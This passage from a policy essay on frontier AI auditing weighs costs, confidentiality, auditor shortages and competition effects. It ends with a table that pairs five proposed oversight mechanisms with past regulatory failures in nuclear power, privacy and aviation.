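Good audits cost more than bad ones. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, though only about $900. Frontier AI audits will cost far more and take up the time of engineers who could be improving the product or its safeguards. The strongest response is to concentrate audits on a few companies and the most dangerous abilities, because fully auditing every chatbot would waste money and leave too few experts for each audit.

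Companies also have good reasons to keep some information secret, but financial auditors and security testers already see confidential material under strict contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a redacted one. This arrangement protects secrets reasonably well, but the public still has to trust whoever reads the full report.

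The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that knowledge of frontier systems accumulates inside the companies that build them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. Organizations could pool their specialists in joint teams, and the factory audits suggest that training in how to audit can matter more than another degree. But some safeguards would make the shortage worse. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues want for people who move between companies and auditors would keep some of the best-qualified people out of jobs they could do well.

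A heavy audit could also protect the largest developers from competition, as privacy rules seem to have done in Google's app store. Thresholds based on capability and a levy based on revenue would spare most small firms. A small company that builds a very capable model would still need an audit, since it would be hard to justify exempting the model from safety checks just because its developer has little money. Part of the levy could pay for that audit. The government should also have the final say over auditing standards, because large developers and established auditors might otherwise write them in their own favor.

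### A small package

Five of these mechanisms would address most of the failures in the earlier cases without a large new bureaucracy. They would not have stopped the political cuts of 2025, although an overseer with several sources of information and money is harder to weaken quickly.

| Part | What it would need for AI | Known failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigator | Power to obtain logs and saved models; public replies to its advice within 90 days | A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island |
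| Confidential reporting | A body that can't punish the people or companies that report | Chubu Electric's managers dismissed employees' concerns about earthquake data |
| Assigned and rotating auditors | A compulsory levy, and a second team to repeat a sample of tests | Facebook chose and paid its own privacy assessor |
| Scheduled review | Rules that stay in force during the review; expiry dates for exemptions | The White House promised in 1997 to reconsider self-regulation but set no deadline |
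| Criteria set in advance | Published thresholds, a reversible trial and a trigger for taking powers back | FAA officials tried to return Boeing's authority in 2023 while the data was getting worse |
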